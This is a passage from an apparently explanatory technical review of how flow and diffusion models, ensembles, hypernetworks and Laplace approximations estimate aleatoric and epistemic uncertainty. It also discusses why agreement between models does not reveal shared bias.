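For probabilities between 0 and 0.5, the variance is larger than the squared bias. A small amount of confusion therefore produces a lot of spread but only a small error in the mean. In the last row, the model has swapped the two inputs, so it is completely wrong but has no spread.

### What the theorem requires

Sharma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealized flow model. Averaged over all inputs, the model's variance is at least the true variance plus the squared bias of its mean. If the output has several dimensions, this holds in every direction.

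The proof first shows that smoothing the velocity makes the model mix the true outcome distributions of nearby inputs. By the law of total variance, the variance of this mixture is the average noise variance of the neighbours plus the variance between their means. Averaged over inputs, the first part equals the true variance, and the second is at least as large as the squared bias, as in the first four rows of the table.

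This requires several assumptions. The model has unlimited data and is smoothed only across inputs, so its velocity can still depend flexibly on time and on the sample's current position. The weights given to neighbouring inputs can't be negative, and their relative sizes are the same at every time and position. The smoothing is symmetric, so B has as much weight in A's output as A has in B's. It also never reverses a pattern across inputs. In the example with two inputs, this last condition prevents the model from giving the neighbour's outcome more than half the time, which excludes the model that swapped the two outcomes. There are also technical conditions, such as finite variances.

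Real networks don't satisfy these assumptions exactly. Sharma and colleagues tested the weighting assumption by fitting one set of weights to the velocities of trained networks. The fit was close for much of the path from noise to data and worse near the end, although the final distributions looked very similar. But other kinds of smoothing can reduce the variance, as in Wang and colleagues' face generators.

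The theorem also holds only on average. Suppose one of ten equally common inputs always gives 1 and the other nine always give 0, and the model can't distinguish between them. It outputs 1 with probability 0.1 for every input, so its variance is 0.09 for each. The squared bias is 0.81 for the unusual input and 0.01 for each of the others, so it also averages 0.09 and the theorem holds. But a user would see the same spread for all ten inputs, even though the squared bias for the unusual one is nine times the variance.

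### Coverage on realistic tasks

Sharma and colleagues also tested flow models in three practical fields. In policy evaluation, the model predicted the total reward that a simulated robot would collect from a given state and action, with later rewards counting for less. In cell biology, it predicted the gene activity of cells after researchers activated certain genes or added a drug or signalling protein. In robot imitation, it predicted the next eight moves in demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block. Sharma and colleagues used ordinary intervals for the rewards. For the other two tasks, they checked whether the real outcome was about as close to the nearest sample as the samples were to each other.

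Before the models began to overfit, coverage on held-out data was roughly at or above the stated level in all three fields. In the reward tasks, predictions with more variance tended to have larger squared errors, a result that goes beyond the theorem because it compares individual predictions. The flow model's intervals were narrower than those from a basic form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out outcomes to set the width, and they changed very little after conformal correction.

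These results don't show how much of the spread came from ignorance. Cells and human demonstrations vary, so even a model that had learned the true process perfectly would need some spread. The held-out cells were a random sample from the same experiments as the training cells and had received the same treatments, so good coverage of them doesn't show that the spread would be large enough for a new drug.

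As training continued, coverage on held-out data fell below the stated level, while coverage on the training data stayed at or above it. An overfitted flow model separates its training examples and so no longer mixes their outcomes, but its predictions for new examples may still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues chose the training cutoff from the loss on held-out data, using a rule of thumb whose threshold differed between fields. Their theorem doesn't guarantee coverage even before overfitting. A developer who wants to rely on the spread therefore needs real outcomes to decide when to stop training and to check whether the intervals reach their stated coverage.

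### Earlier evidence from diffusion models

Spread and error can rise together in diffusion models. Shu and Barati Farimani (2024), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, drew 16 samples per input from each of three models that simulate physical systems such as turbulent flow. They call the method "zero-shot" because the training loss has no term for estimating uncertainty. For all three models, the variance of the samples was highly correlated with the prediction error.

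For each model, they averaged the variance and the error over the test simulations and compared the two averages across time steps. Two of the models predict each step from their own earlier output, so both errors and small differences between samples can grow over time. A strong correlation over time therefore doesn't show that the least accurate simulation at a given time step would have the highest variance.

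The same study also gives evidence that samples can share an error. For the third model, which reconstructs detailed flows from coarse ones, averaging 16 samples reduced the relative error only from 0.375 to 0.366, so the samples must have shared most of the error. For the model of turbulent flow that runs on its own output, averaging reduced the error from 0.552 to 0.397. The variance can thus help show when errors are large yet account for only a small part of their size.

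Some similar evidence comes from medicine. In *Brain Latent Progression* (2025), a diffusion model predicts how a patient's brain scans will change. Its estimated uncertainty was greater for predictions further ahead, and higher uncertainty was associated with higher squared error.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) treats uncertainty in the network's prediction as extra random noise at each denoising step, which is another way ignorance could widen the spread. If the sampler adds noise with variance σ² and this uncertainty has variance η², the step's total variance is σ² + η². This is plausible when the network's errors vary from step to step. But a network with fixed weights can also err in the same direction at every step, which would shift all the samples instead of spreading them out.

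### Telling ignorance from randomness

If a flow model outputs +1 and −1 equally often, we can't tell from its samples whether the outcome is random or the model has failed to distinguish two inputs that each have a predictable outcome.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proposes separating the two kinds of uncertainty by training a model on pairs of real answers to the same input. The model sees one answer while predicting the other. If the model has confused A and B, seeing the first answer helps a lot because both answers in a pair are always the same, but it doesn't help if the outcomes are independent coin flips. A calibrated model of such pairs can be used to calculate confidence intervals for the true probabilities. The method requires two independent outcomes for the same input, which are easy to collect when several people can answer the same question but impossible to collect for the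 weather on a particular day.

### Which errors widen the spread

Experiments with flow models show that one model's spread can sometimes reflect its ignorance. In the examples with A and B and with the fast wave, the training data contained different outcomes for inputs that the model treated alike. The model couldn't fit them all with a single prediction, so it learned a wider distribution.

Many errors don't cause such a conflict. Thermometers that all read too high agree with each other, and a model can't fit the data badly at Young's location 1 because there is no data there.

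Limited data can even make the spread too small. Suppose a model uses maximum likelihood to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from ten draws, and the true variance is 1. The fitted mean is closer to those ten draws than the true mean is, so the fitted variance averages only 0.9, while the fitted mean's squared error on a new draw averages 1.1.

A wide spread can therefore be a sign that the model has missed a pattern in its training data, but a narrow spread is much weaker evidence that the model is right.

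## Comparing several plausible models

Even when one model's samples are all similar, another model that fits the training data equally well may produce different ones. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers obtain several plausible settings of the weights, run the model with each setting on the same input, using the same random numbers where possible, and measure how much the outputs differ. Because the weights vary, the epistemic term in the law of total variance can now be nonzero.

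When the models predict a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is the variance of the models' means. Images and text are harder to compare.

### What to compare

Comparing only the means of several models can miss disagreements between them. Suppose one model gives +1 or −1 with equal probability and another always gives 0. Both have a mean of 0, so the variance between means is zero, although the models never produce the same outcome. The problem is worse with images, because the average of many different dog photographs is a blur. One solution is to compare the models' whole distributions, for example by KL divergence.

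Another method is to start every model from the same noise and compare individual samples. This suits diffusion models because the true process fixes the best possible prediction at each noise level, so two networks that had learned the process perfectly would turn the same noise into the same image. With imperfect networks, the comparison can exaggerate small differences. Suppose one model turns starting noise above 0 into +1 and the rest into −1, while a second model puts the boundary at 0.01. With standard normal noise, the first model produces +1 50% of the time and the second 49.6%, so their learned processes are almost the same, but they give opposite results from a starting value of 0.005.

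Language models are harder to compare. Once two models sample different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so sharing random numbers no longer helps. Fehlauer and colleagues avoided this by comparing next-token probabilities after the same text. Even so, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer in different tokens, and moving a dog a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values but not what the picture shows. To compare meanings, researchers need another network that converts each text or picture into a vector, and the result depends on which features that network captures.

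### Training an ensemble

The most direct way to obtain several plausible models is to train them, but large image generators take a long time to train. Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, give 35 days as the time needed to train one ImageNet model on a single graphics processor. They started from a pretrained model with 456 million weights and retrained only the layer that converts a class label, such as "grey fox", into numbers for the rest of the network, which has 512 thousand weights. They trained five versions of this layer, from different initial weights and on different selections of images. Each version took seven days on a newer processor, and the method cut training time by 87% compared with training a full model.

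To generate images, one randomly chosen member of the ensemble removes the noise up to a branching point, and then all five continue separately from the same partly denoised image. The sampler is deterministic, so each member predicts a single next image. Berry and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the image and the choice of member from the distances between these predictions:

Î = −(1/5) Σᵢ ln[(1/5) Σⱼ exp(−Dᵢⱼ)]

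Dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the predictions of members i and j. If all five members agree, every distance is 0, so the expression in square brackets is 1 and the estimate is 0. If all five are far apart, only each member's comparison with itself contributes, so the expression in brackets is 1/5 and the estimate reaches its maximum of ln 5 ≈ 1.609. If four members agree and the fifth is far from them, the estimate is 0.50.

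The members drift apart once they continue separately, so the estimate approaches 1.609 for every class if it is taken too late. Berry and colleagues therefore take it immediately after the branching point. Its size also depends on the scale of the numbers that represent the image. If the members' deterministic predictions all differ, even slightly, each prediction reveals which member made it and the exact mutual information would be 1.609, so the formula is better understood as a graded measure of disagreement.

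For the test, each member received one image per class for 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 10 per class for another 100, and 100 per class for a third 100. For the other 700 classes, every member received all of the roughly 1,300 images in each class. The estimate was lower, on average, for classes with more images, and the members' pictures of these classes were more alike. When the members branched at the start, the average structural similarity between their pictures (1 means identical) was 0.51 for the classes with all their images and 0.36 for the classes with one image.

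Part of this contrast comes from how Berry and colleagues divided the data. All members saw the same images of the full classes, so they could differ on those classes only through randomness in training. For the other classes, they usually saw different images, which gave them another reason to differ. Neither source of disagreement reveals an error in the frozen part of the network, because all five members share it.

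### Generating the weights with another network

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (Chan, Molina and Metzler, 2024) introduces HyperDM, which uses a hypernetwork to imitate an ensemble of diffusion models. During training, the hypernetwork turns random vectors into weights for a diffusion model, and the training algorithm adjusts only the hypernetwork to reduce the diffusion model's error. After training, each new random vector produces another set of weights. Ten sets of weights with 100 samples each give 1,000 predictions, and the law of total variance splits their variance into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

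On a dataset of lung scans, HyperDM took 48.5 minutes to train, compared with 441 minutes for an ensemble of ten diffusion models. A single model with random units switched off during prediction took 47 minutes, but its reconstructions were clearly worse. HyperDM is harder to apply to very large models, because a hypernetwork usually needs an output for every weight it generates.

The training objective rewards accurate predictions, not variety. Chan and colleagues argue that the hypernetwork won't settle on a single set of weights, because many sets fit the data about equally well. That is a reason to expect some variety in the weights, but not a reason to expect the same amount as in the posterior.

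They first tested HyperDM on points scattered around a sine curve. When the noise variance was 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 or 0.64, the aleatoric estimate was 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 or 0.64. For the epistemic part they had no true value to compare with, so they checked only whether it fell as the dataset grew. With 100, 200, 400 and 800 points and a noise variance of 0.01, it did:

| Training points | HyperDM's epistemic variance | Epistemic variance from a Bayesian neural network |
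|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000192 | 0.091 |
| 200 | 0.0000220 | 0.071 |
| 400 | 0.0000117 | 0.050 |
| 800 | 0.00000183 | 0.012 |

The Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, shows the same trend on the same data. But with 800 points its estimate is more than 6,000 times HyperDM's, so at most one of them can be close to right. A rough calculation suggests that HyperDM's estimate is too small. In ordinary regression, the variance of a fitted value is at least the noise variance divided by the number of points, unless prior assumptions restrict the curve. Here that minimum is 0.01/800 = 0.0000125, about seven times HyperDM's estimate.

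Chan and colleagues also tested whether the epistemic part would reveal unfamiliar inputs. They inserted metal implants along the spine in a lung scan and an artificial hot spot over northeastern Canada in a temperature map. HyperDM and the ensemble both highlighted the implants, and HyperDM isolated the hot spot more clearly. The model with units switched off missed both. These are visual comparisons of individual altered images, so they don't give detection or false-alarm rates.

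### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Developers can apply the Laplace approximation to a trained model. The method treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian around it. The Gaussian is narrow if the loss rises steeply away from the peak, because the data then rule out most nearby settings, and wide if the loss is nearly flat.

For a single weight, suppose that the total loss near the trained value θ̂ rises by ½h(θ − θ̂)². The Gaussian then has variance 1/h. When the weight is the mean of ten draws with variance 1, h is 10 and the standard deviation is 0.316, the same standard error as before. For a network, a matrix H holds the curvatures, and the covariance of the weights is approximately

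Σ_θ = (H + λI)⁻¹

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite and I is the identity matrix. If the matrix J gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight, the covariance of the outputs is about J Σ_θ Jᵀ.

The Gaussian describes only one peak. The earlier example of a model with two clusters and data at three corners has three equally good solutions. A Laplace approximation around one of them leaves out the other two, but an ensemble with different seeds could find all three.

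The matrix H is also very large, with 2.5 × 10¹⁷ entries for a network with 500 million weights. Researchers therefore often treat only the last layer as uncertain and the rest of the network as exactly known.

*BayesDiff* (Kou, Gan and colleagues, 2023) uses this last-layer version to estimate the uncertainty of each pixel in a generated image. At every denoising step, the Gaussian over the weights gives a variance for the predicted noise. To calculate the variance of the image after that step, BayesDiff combines this with the variance of the partly denoised image, the covariance between the image and the predicted noise, and any noise the sampler adds. It estimates the covariance by drawing ten possible versions of the image and running the network on each. Doing this only at some steps keeps the total time to at most twice that of ordinary sampling.

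Kou and colleagues then generated 60,000 images with each of several models and kept the 50,000 with the lowest total uncertainty. Compared with random selection, this improved FID from 7.24 to 6.81 for the generator U-ViT at 256 × 256 pixels, and from 8.68 to 8.48 for ADM, an older generator. The images with high uncertainty tended to have cluttered backgrounds, which can be realistic.

### Comparing what the images show

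Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, use the same last-layer approximation but compare complete images. They draw one set of last-layer weights and keep it for a whole run, as an ensemble would, whereas BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every denoising step. They generate five images this way, each from the same noise that produced the original image. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, converts all six images into vectors. The uncertainty score is the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to these vectors, so it is high when the images differ in content.

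They generated 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest scores. They also tested two existing measures, realism and rarity, which compare each generated image with a reference set of real ones and don't vary any weights. The table gives the results for U-ViT, including precision (quality) and recall (variety).

| Selection rule | FID (lower is better) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
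| Random | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Realism | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Rarity | 8.37 | 67.2 | 67.8 |

Generative uncertainty had the best FID on U-ViT, but realism did better on ADM (9.76 against 10.14). Realism and rarity also had much higher precision on both models. A developer who has a reference set of real images may therefore do as well without estimating epistemic uncertainty. Still, the uncertainty score seems to add useful information, because combining it with realism lowered the FID on U-ViT to 7.60.

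Comparing the images semantically matters a great deal. When Jazbec and colleagues calculated the same kind of uncertainty from pixels, the ranking mostly separated cluttered backgrounds from plain ones, as BayesDiff's did. They also ranked ADM's images by the probability the model assigned to them, which gave an FID of 11.86, slightly worse than the 11.31 of a random selection.

Recall fell because the filter removed more images from the classes the model was more uncertain about. Filtering can raise average image quality while making the output less representative of the true process.

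The full method needs 250 runs of the network for each image, on top of the 50 that produce it. A reduced version generates one extra image in 25 steps. On ADM it achieved an FID of 10.36, nearly as good as the full method's 10.14. A single alternative model was therefore enough for most of the improvement, although so few images can't give an accurate estimate of variance. The method also improved a flow-matching model's FID from 11.80 to 10.48. But CLIP works on natural images, so molecules or weather maps would need another way to compare content.

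### Carrying weight uncertainty through the steps

Both methods treat fewer than 1% of the weights as uncertain. Gupta and colleagues propose FLARE (Fisher–Laplace Randomized Estimator), a method for diffusion models that draws on the whole network. FLARE also excludes the sampler's noise, which BayesDiff includes when the sampler is random.

One step of an ordinary diffusion sampler is

xₜ₋₁ = aₜxₜ − bₜε(xₜ) + noise

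where ε(xₜ) is the noise that the network predicts in the current image xₜ, and the schedule fixes aₜ and bₜ. FLARE follows one such run and updates an estimate of the covariance that comes from the weights:

Σₜ₋₁ = aₜ²Σₜ + bₜ²JₜΣ_θJₜᵀ

The estimate starts at zero, because the initial noise doesn't depend on the weights. The first term carries forward the uncertainty from earlier steps, and the second adds the uncertainty in the current prediction. The sample's score is the sum of the final variances over all pixels or values.

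Calculating this for every weight would take too much computation, so FLARE selects weights at random from all layers and treats the others as known. In one experiment, it used 4,412 of a network's 72,496 weights and did better than using only the last layer, which had 10,320. The improvement therefore can't come from using more weights. In a separate test that kept between 1% and 50% of the weights, results became stable at about 10–30%.

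Gupta and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error from using a random subset shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of selected weights. The proof assumes that the network has more weights than the training set has numbers. The training set in that experiment had 640,000 numbers (8,000 sequences of 80 values), so the proof doesn't cover it. The quantity in the proof also assigns zero uncertainty to combinations of weights that the data leave undetermined, such as those that affect only location 1 in Young's example, even though these combinations should be the most uncertain.

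### What the recursion leaves out

FLARE's formula omits two dependencies. The first is between errors at different steps, because every step uses the same weights. A wrong weight that pushes the image in one direction at one step may push it in the same direction at the next. Suppose each of two steps adds an error with variance v, and nothing else changes the image. If the two errors are always equal, their sum has variance 4v, but adding the variances gives only 2v.

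Gupta and colleagues derive a term for this dependence but drop it, assuming that the earlier and new errors are approximately uncorrelated. To check this assumption, they ran the sampler with many different weights but the same noise. Omitting the term changed the final score by an average of only 0.003% for one dataset and 0.005% for another.

The second dependency is the network's response to a changed image. If different weights alter xₜ, the network receives a different input and predicts different noise, which can correct or amplify the change. Neither FLARE's formula nor the fuller one has a term for this response. BayesDiff's covariance between the image and the predicted noise captures part of it.

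This omission can make FLARE overestimate how much of an early disturbance remains. In the earlier example of normally distributed data with variance 1 and step noise of 0.01, the exact sampler multiplies any change in the current value by √0.99, because the prediction adjusts to the change. FLARE multiplies it by aₜ, which is 1/√0.99. After 100 steps, the variance of an early disturbance has shrunk to 0.37 of its original size, but FLARE's estimate has grown to 2.73 times the original.

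FLARE can therefore give too much weight to uncertainty from the early steps. This also complicates the check on the first dependency, since the dropped term may look small partly because the total is too large. If the total were too large by the same factor for every sample, the samples' ranking wouldn't change, but in a real network the response can differ between samples.

### Samples between modes

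A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates much of its probability. When data have several separate modes, a diffusion model sometimes generates false samples in the gaps, because a smooth network can't switch abruptly from one mode to the next. Gupta and colleagues tested whether their score identifies such samples. Their data formed nine clusters in a 3 × 3 grid, with neighbouring centres 1 unit apart, and each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05. A point halfway between two neighbours is ten standard deviations from both centres, so the true process would practically never produce it.

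In Gupta and colleagues' plots, BayesDiff assigned low uncertainty to samples between the clusters, and a last-layer version of FLARE assigned even less. FLARE itself assigned them high uncertainty, and a fixed cutoff removed them. Gupta and colleagues give no numerical scores for this test. They found the same pattern with a deterministic sampler, which adds no step noise that BayesDiff could include, so sampling noise can't fully explain BayesDiff's failure.

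They measured performance on three sets of artificial time series: sine waves that start upwards or downwards, chirps (waves whose frequency rises) and damped waves (which die away). For each method, they kept the half of the generated series with the lowest uncertainty, or the lowest quarter for chirps. They then trained a classifier to distinguish generated series from real ones. "Gap closure" is the percentage by which filtering shrinks the gap between the classifier's accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing. If accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, for example, the gap closure is 50%.

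| Dataset | BayesDiff | Last layer only | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 13.4% | 47.2% | 93.1% |
| Chirps | 41.7% | 59.1% | 74.3% |
| Damped waves | 10.4% | −18.8% | 85.0% |

The negative value means that filtering made the generated series easier to recognize. FLARE performed best on all three datasets, although its result for damped waves is 76.2% in the paper's text and 85.0% in the results table. The table also omits HyperDM, which the introduction lists as a baseline. The largest network in these experiments had 72,496 weights, compared with about 500 million in U-ViT, so FLARE's advantage may not carry over to large image generators.

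### Ranking samples and measuring uncertainty

Multiplying every FLARE score by 100 would not change which samples the filter keeps, so filtering tests check only whether a method puts samples in a useful order. Berry and colleagues' class comparison and the test with the inserted hot spot also check relative size.

An uncertainty score can rank samples usefully even if the posterior behind it is inaccurate. Jazbec and colleagues set two constants that control the width of their Gaussian to 1 and estimated the curvature from 1–2% of the training images. Their score was still a good filter, but there is little reason to expect its absolute size to be right. A user who wants a 90% interval needs the size to be accurate as well as the ranking.

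Researchers could check the size of a method's estimate on an artificial problem where they know the true process. They could draw many datasets, train a model on each, and compare how much the outputs vary for a given input with the method's estimate from one dataset. None of these five methods has passed such a test for an image generator. The sine-curve experiment with HyperDM comes closest to such a test, and the two estimates in it differed by a factor of thousands.

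### Uncertainty about a model's score

Chance in training also affects the scores used to compare generative models, as Dufour and colleagues found for FID. In their 2025 position paper, Morales and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore report a score's uncertainty, which they define as its variance across training runs. Their broader definition adds the variation from calculating the score with limited numbers of real and generated samples. They also point out that a mathematical upper bound on a model's error can't replace this measurement, because it describes the worst case and doesn't show how much the results usually vary.

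One proposal is to train several models and plot a band instead of a single precision-recall curve. At each level of recall, the band runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the models' precision. The proposal uses percentiles rather than standard deviations because a few failed runs can inflate a standard deviation and push the upper edge of the band above 1, which is impossible for precision.

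Morales and colleagues illustrate the proposal with their 30 small diffusion models of each type. Across 44.2% of the curve, networks with four processing blocks had significantly higher precision than networks with two. However, they ran a separate significance test at each of 500 points on the curve and didn't correct for the number of tests, so chance could account for some of that 44.2%. They acknowledge that a correction is needed. They also acknowledge that training so many models takes a lot of computation, and suggest that hypernetworks might reduce it.

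The band measures how consistent the models' scores are, not how much the models agree. Two models can have the same precision and recall but make different mistakes. A narrow band can help a developer choose between training methods, but a user who wants to know whether other plausible models would produce a similar sample still has to compare the samples.

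## What disagreement between models leaves out

Five weather models trained on data from thermometers that all read 2°C too high can agree almost perfectly and still be about 2°C wrong. Disagreement between models measures how much the result of training varies, not how far the typical result is from the truth. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on disagreement can therefore be small when the error is large.

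### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a developer trains the same type of model many times, with a new dataset and a new seed each time. For any proper scoring rule, the average loss on real outcomes for a given input is

expected loss = H(p*) + D(p*, q̄) + E[D(q̄, q)]

Here D(a, b) is the extra loss from forecasting b when outcomes follow a. For the log score, it is the KL divergence. The central forecast, q̄, minimizes the average divergence D(q̄, q) to the trained models' forecasts, q. H(p*) is the noise, the loss that would remain even if the forecast matched the true process, p*. D(p*, q̄) is the bias, and E[D(q̄, q)] is the variance. With squared error, q̄ is the ordinary average of the predictions, and the bias term is the squared distance between that average and the true mean.

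In an invented example with the log score, training produces two equally common models. One gives an 80% chance of rain and the other 90%, but the true chance is 50%. Those forecasts are odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. For a yes-or-no event, the central forecast has the geometric mean of the odds, which is 6 to 1, or about 86%. The average loss in bits is then

1.53 = 1 + 0.515 + 0.015

The noise is 1 bit and can't be avoided. Of the remaining 0.53 bits, less than 3% is variance and the rest is bias. The developer can estimate only the variance from the disagreement between the two models, because calculating the bias requires the true chance of rain.

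### An ensemble that misses a curve

Jiménez and colleagues tested this on the curve sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) for x between 0 and 1, which oscillates rapidly on the left and flattens out on the right. The noise has a standard deviation of x². On the left, the curve is hard to learn but there is almost no noise, so a good method should report high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty there.

In the deep ensemble (several networks trained on the same data from different initial weights), by contrast, the predicted variance accounted for the error where the ensemble missed the oscillations. The networks disagreed little because they had all learned similar smooth curves.

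With 100 training points, the ensemble's predictions were off by 0.147 on average. The average squared error of its mean must be at least 0.147², or 0.022, which is three times the ensemble's epistemic variance of 0.007. With 500 points, the squared error was at least 0.010 and the epistemic variance was 0.004. Disagreement fell as the dataset grew, even in places where the mean was still wrong.

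### Retraining on fresh data

Because the researchers had invented the curve, they could also draw as many new datasets from it as they liked. They drew 20 and trained ten networks on each, with different initial weights. The variance among these 200 networks includes variation from both the data and the training, so it can serve as a reference for methods that use only one dataset.

They compared the reference with an ensemble of ten networks. In their plots, removing data variation from the reference brought it much closer to the ensemble's estimates. They conclude that a deep ensemble captures only training variation, which makes sense because all its members share a dataset.

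The averages suggest an even larger shortfall. With 100 points, the reference variance was 0.041, about six times the ensemble's 0.007. Training variation made up most of the reference variance at almost every point, so the ensemble probably missed some of it too. The training schedules may explain part of the gap, because the reference networks made 500 passes through the data at every dataset size, while the ensemble's members made 50, 250 or 500.

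Bootstrap ensembles are meant to include data variation by training each member on a random selection from the dataset, which imitates drawing a new dataset. In this experiment, each selection was 60% the size of the dataset, and the bootstrap ensemble did no better than the deep ensemble. Resampling can't add new examples, so if the dataset contains no example of a rare event, no member trains on one.

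For a test on real data, the researchers divided records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips from 2016 into 100 separate parts of about 12,000 trips. They trained five networks on each part to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The reference variance among these 500 networks was 0.0129, with 0.0096 from training variation and 0.0033 from data variation. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a variance of 0.0083, which is 86% of the training variation but only 64% of the total. The ensemble's variance was below the reference for most test trips (80% according to the paper's text, 70% according to a figure caption).

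Even the reference leaves out errors that all the networks share. For example, all the training trips took place before June, so the 500 networks could all make the same wrong prediction for summer traffic.

The table shows the average epistemic variance from several methods. Variational inference fits a simple probability distribution to the weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples weights from the posterior by simulation.

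| Method | Curve, 100 points | Curve, 500 points | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (retrained networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Random units switched off | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |

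Jiménez and colleagues found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation gave estimates above the reference in all three tests, which contradicts their statement that the estimates of all the methods fell systematically below it. With 100 points, the Laplace estimate was about 100 times the reference and varied greatly between runs.

### Face generators that agree

A well-known case of agreement between generative models appears in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023). Kadkhodaie and colleagues reduced photographs of celebrities' faces to 80 × 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. They then trained two diffusion models on separate sets of these images, each containing between 1 and 100,000 images, and generated faces from both models using the same random noise.

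With up to 100 training images, each model reproduced the images it was trained on, so the two models' outputs differed. With 1,000, the generated faces still resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the closest images in either training set. The same pattern appeared with photographs of bedrooms and with a second type of network.

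This is strong evidence that data variation had become small, though not zero. From at least one starting point, the two models diverged about halfway through sampling and produced different faces. Pavlova and Wei also found that models trained on this many faces still disagreed about fine detail.

The agreement depends mostly on using the same noise at each sampling step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, repeated the experiment with the original models and varied the starting noise separately from the noise that the sampler adds at each step. When the added noise was the same, the final images had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, which fell only to 0.89 when the starting noise differed. When the added noise differed, the similarity was 0.02. Two runs of a single model also give different faces when the noise differs,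 so the low similarity doesn't mean that the models had learned different processes.

Emmerling and colleagues then trained two new models on just 500 butterfly photographs each. These also generated similar images from the same added noise, although they were poor at cleaning very noisy images. Models can therefore start to agree before they are accurate.

### Agreement and accuracy

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as variance close to zero, and state that this doesn't guarantee low bias. They warn that realistic images don't guarantee it either. Nobody knows the best possible denoiser for photographs of faces, so they measured bias on artificial images for which they could work out the best denoiser.

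One training set contained 100,000 pictures of a disk that differed in only five ways: the disk's position in two directions, its size, its brightness, and the brightness of the background. When there is little noise, the best denoiser keeps only the part of the noise that looks like one of these five changes. The trained network also kept noise that formed ripples along the disk's edge and across the background. It fell further short of the best possible result as the noise decreased.

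In another test, they shuffled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random order for every face. The best possible denoiser for these images is exactly as good as the best possible one for ordinary faces, because it could put the pixels back in place, clean the image and return the pixels to their shuffled order. But the network they trained did much worse on the shuffled faces than on ordinary ones.

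The researchers explain both results by the network's built-in bias toward wavy patterns that follow the outlines in an image. This bias suits photographs but not disks or scrambled faces. They didn't report whether pairs of models agreed on these images, but a bias that comes from the network's design would affect both models in a pair. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of this bias in convolutional networks but not in transformers.

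Wang and colleagues give an even simpler example of agreement without accuracy. They calculated the best linear denoiser for each of two separate sets of faces. The two linear models generated nearly identical images and agreed more closely than neural networks did, so their variance was lower. But linear models are less flexible and learn only the mean and covariance of the images, so their approximation error, or bias, was larger.

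### Scoring the models' samples

As described earlier, Alamri and colleagues score outcomes drawn from the models under the true process. With several models and the log score, the average loss is

expected loss = KL(q_avg‖p*) + I(y; θ) + E_θ[H(y|θ)]

Here q_avg is the ordinary average of the models' forecasts. The mutual information I(y; θ) and the average entropy E_θ[H(y|θ)] are the usual estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively. Only the bias, KL(q_avg‖p*), requires knowing the true process to calculate.

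The two rain models' forecasts average 85%. The table gives the three parts of the loss, in bits, for different true chances of rain.

| True chance of rain | Bias | Mutual information | Average entropy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.41 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 2.02 |

The epistemic and aleatoric estimates are the same in every row, although the models are nearly right in one case and badly wrong in another.

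Jiménez and colleagues count bias as epistemic uncertainty and conclude that existing estimates are incomplete because they leave it out. Alamri and colleagues treat bias as a comparison with the outside world rather than a kind of uncertainty, so they don't regard its absence as a failure. They discuss a 2026 benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, which combines real inputs, such as measurements of shellfish, with simulated outcomes from a known process. The uncertainty estimates in that benchmark followed the variance but responded only weakly to bias, which is the result Alamri and colleagues expect.

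The dispute is mostly about terminology, since both groups agree that comparing models can't reveal the bias. But the broader definition has a good case behind it. A developer who suspects that all the networks smooth the data too much is uncertain which process is right, and the networks' agreement doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

### More varied models

Developers can detect some shared bias by comparing models that differ in more than their random seeds. An error made by every model in a narrow set may not be made by every model in a wider one, where it would show up as disagreement.

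For example, suppose ten draws from a normal distribution average 1, and a developer estimates the mean with the penalty described earlier, which is equivalent to adding ten observations of zero. The estimate is 0.5 for every seed. A model fitted without the penalty gives 1. The difference shows how strongly the result depends on the penalty, but not which estimate is closer to the true mean.

Changing the network's design can also change what a model generates. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), slightly different versions of one common design generated different images, although all were trained on the same 1,000 faces and started from the same noise. One version, in which too large an area of the input influenced each output pixel, copied its training images exactly. Comparing several copies of one version with different seeds might not have revealed how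 much the result depended on the design.

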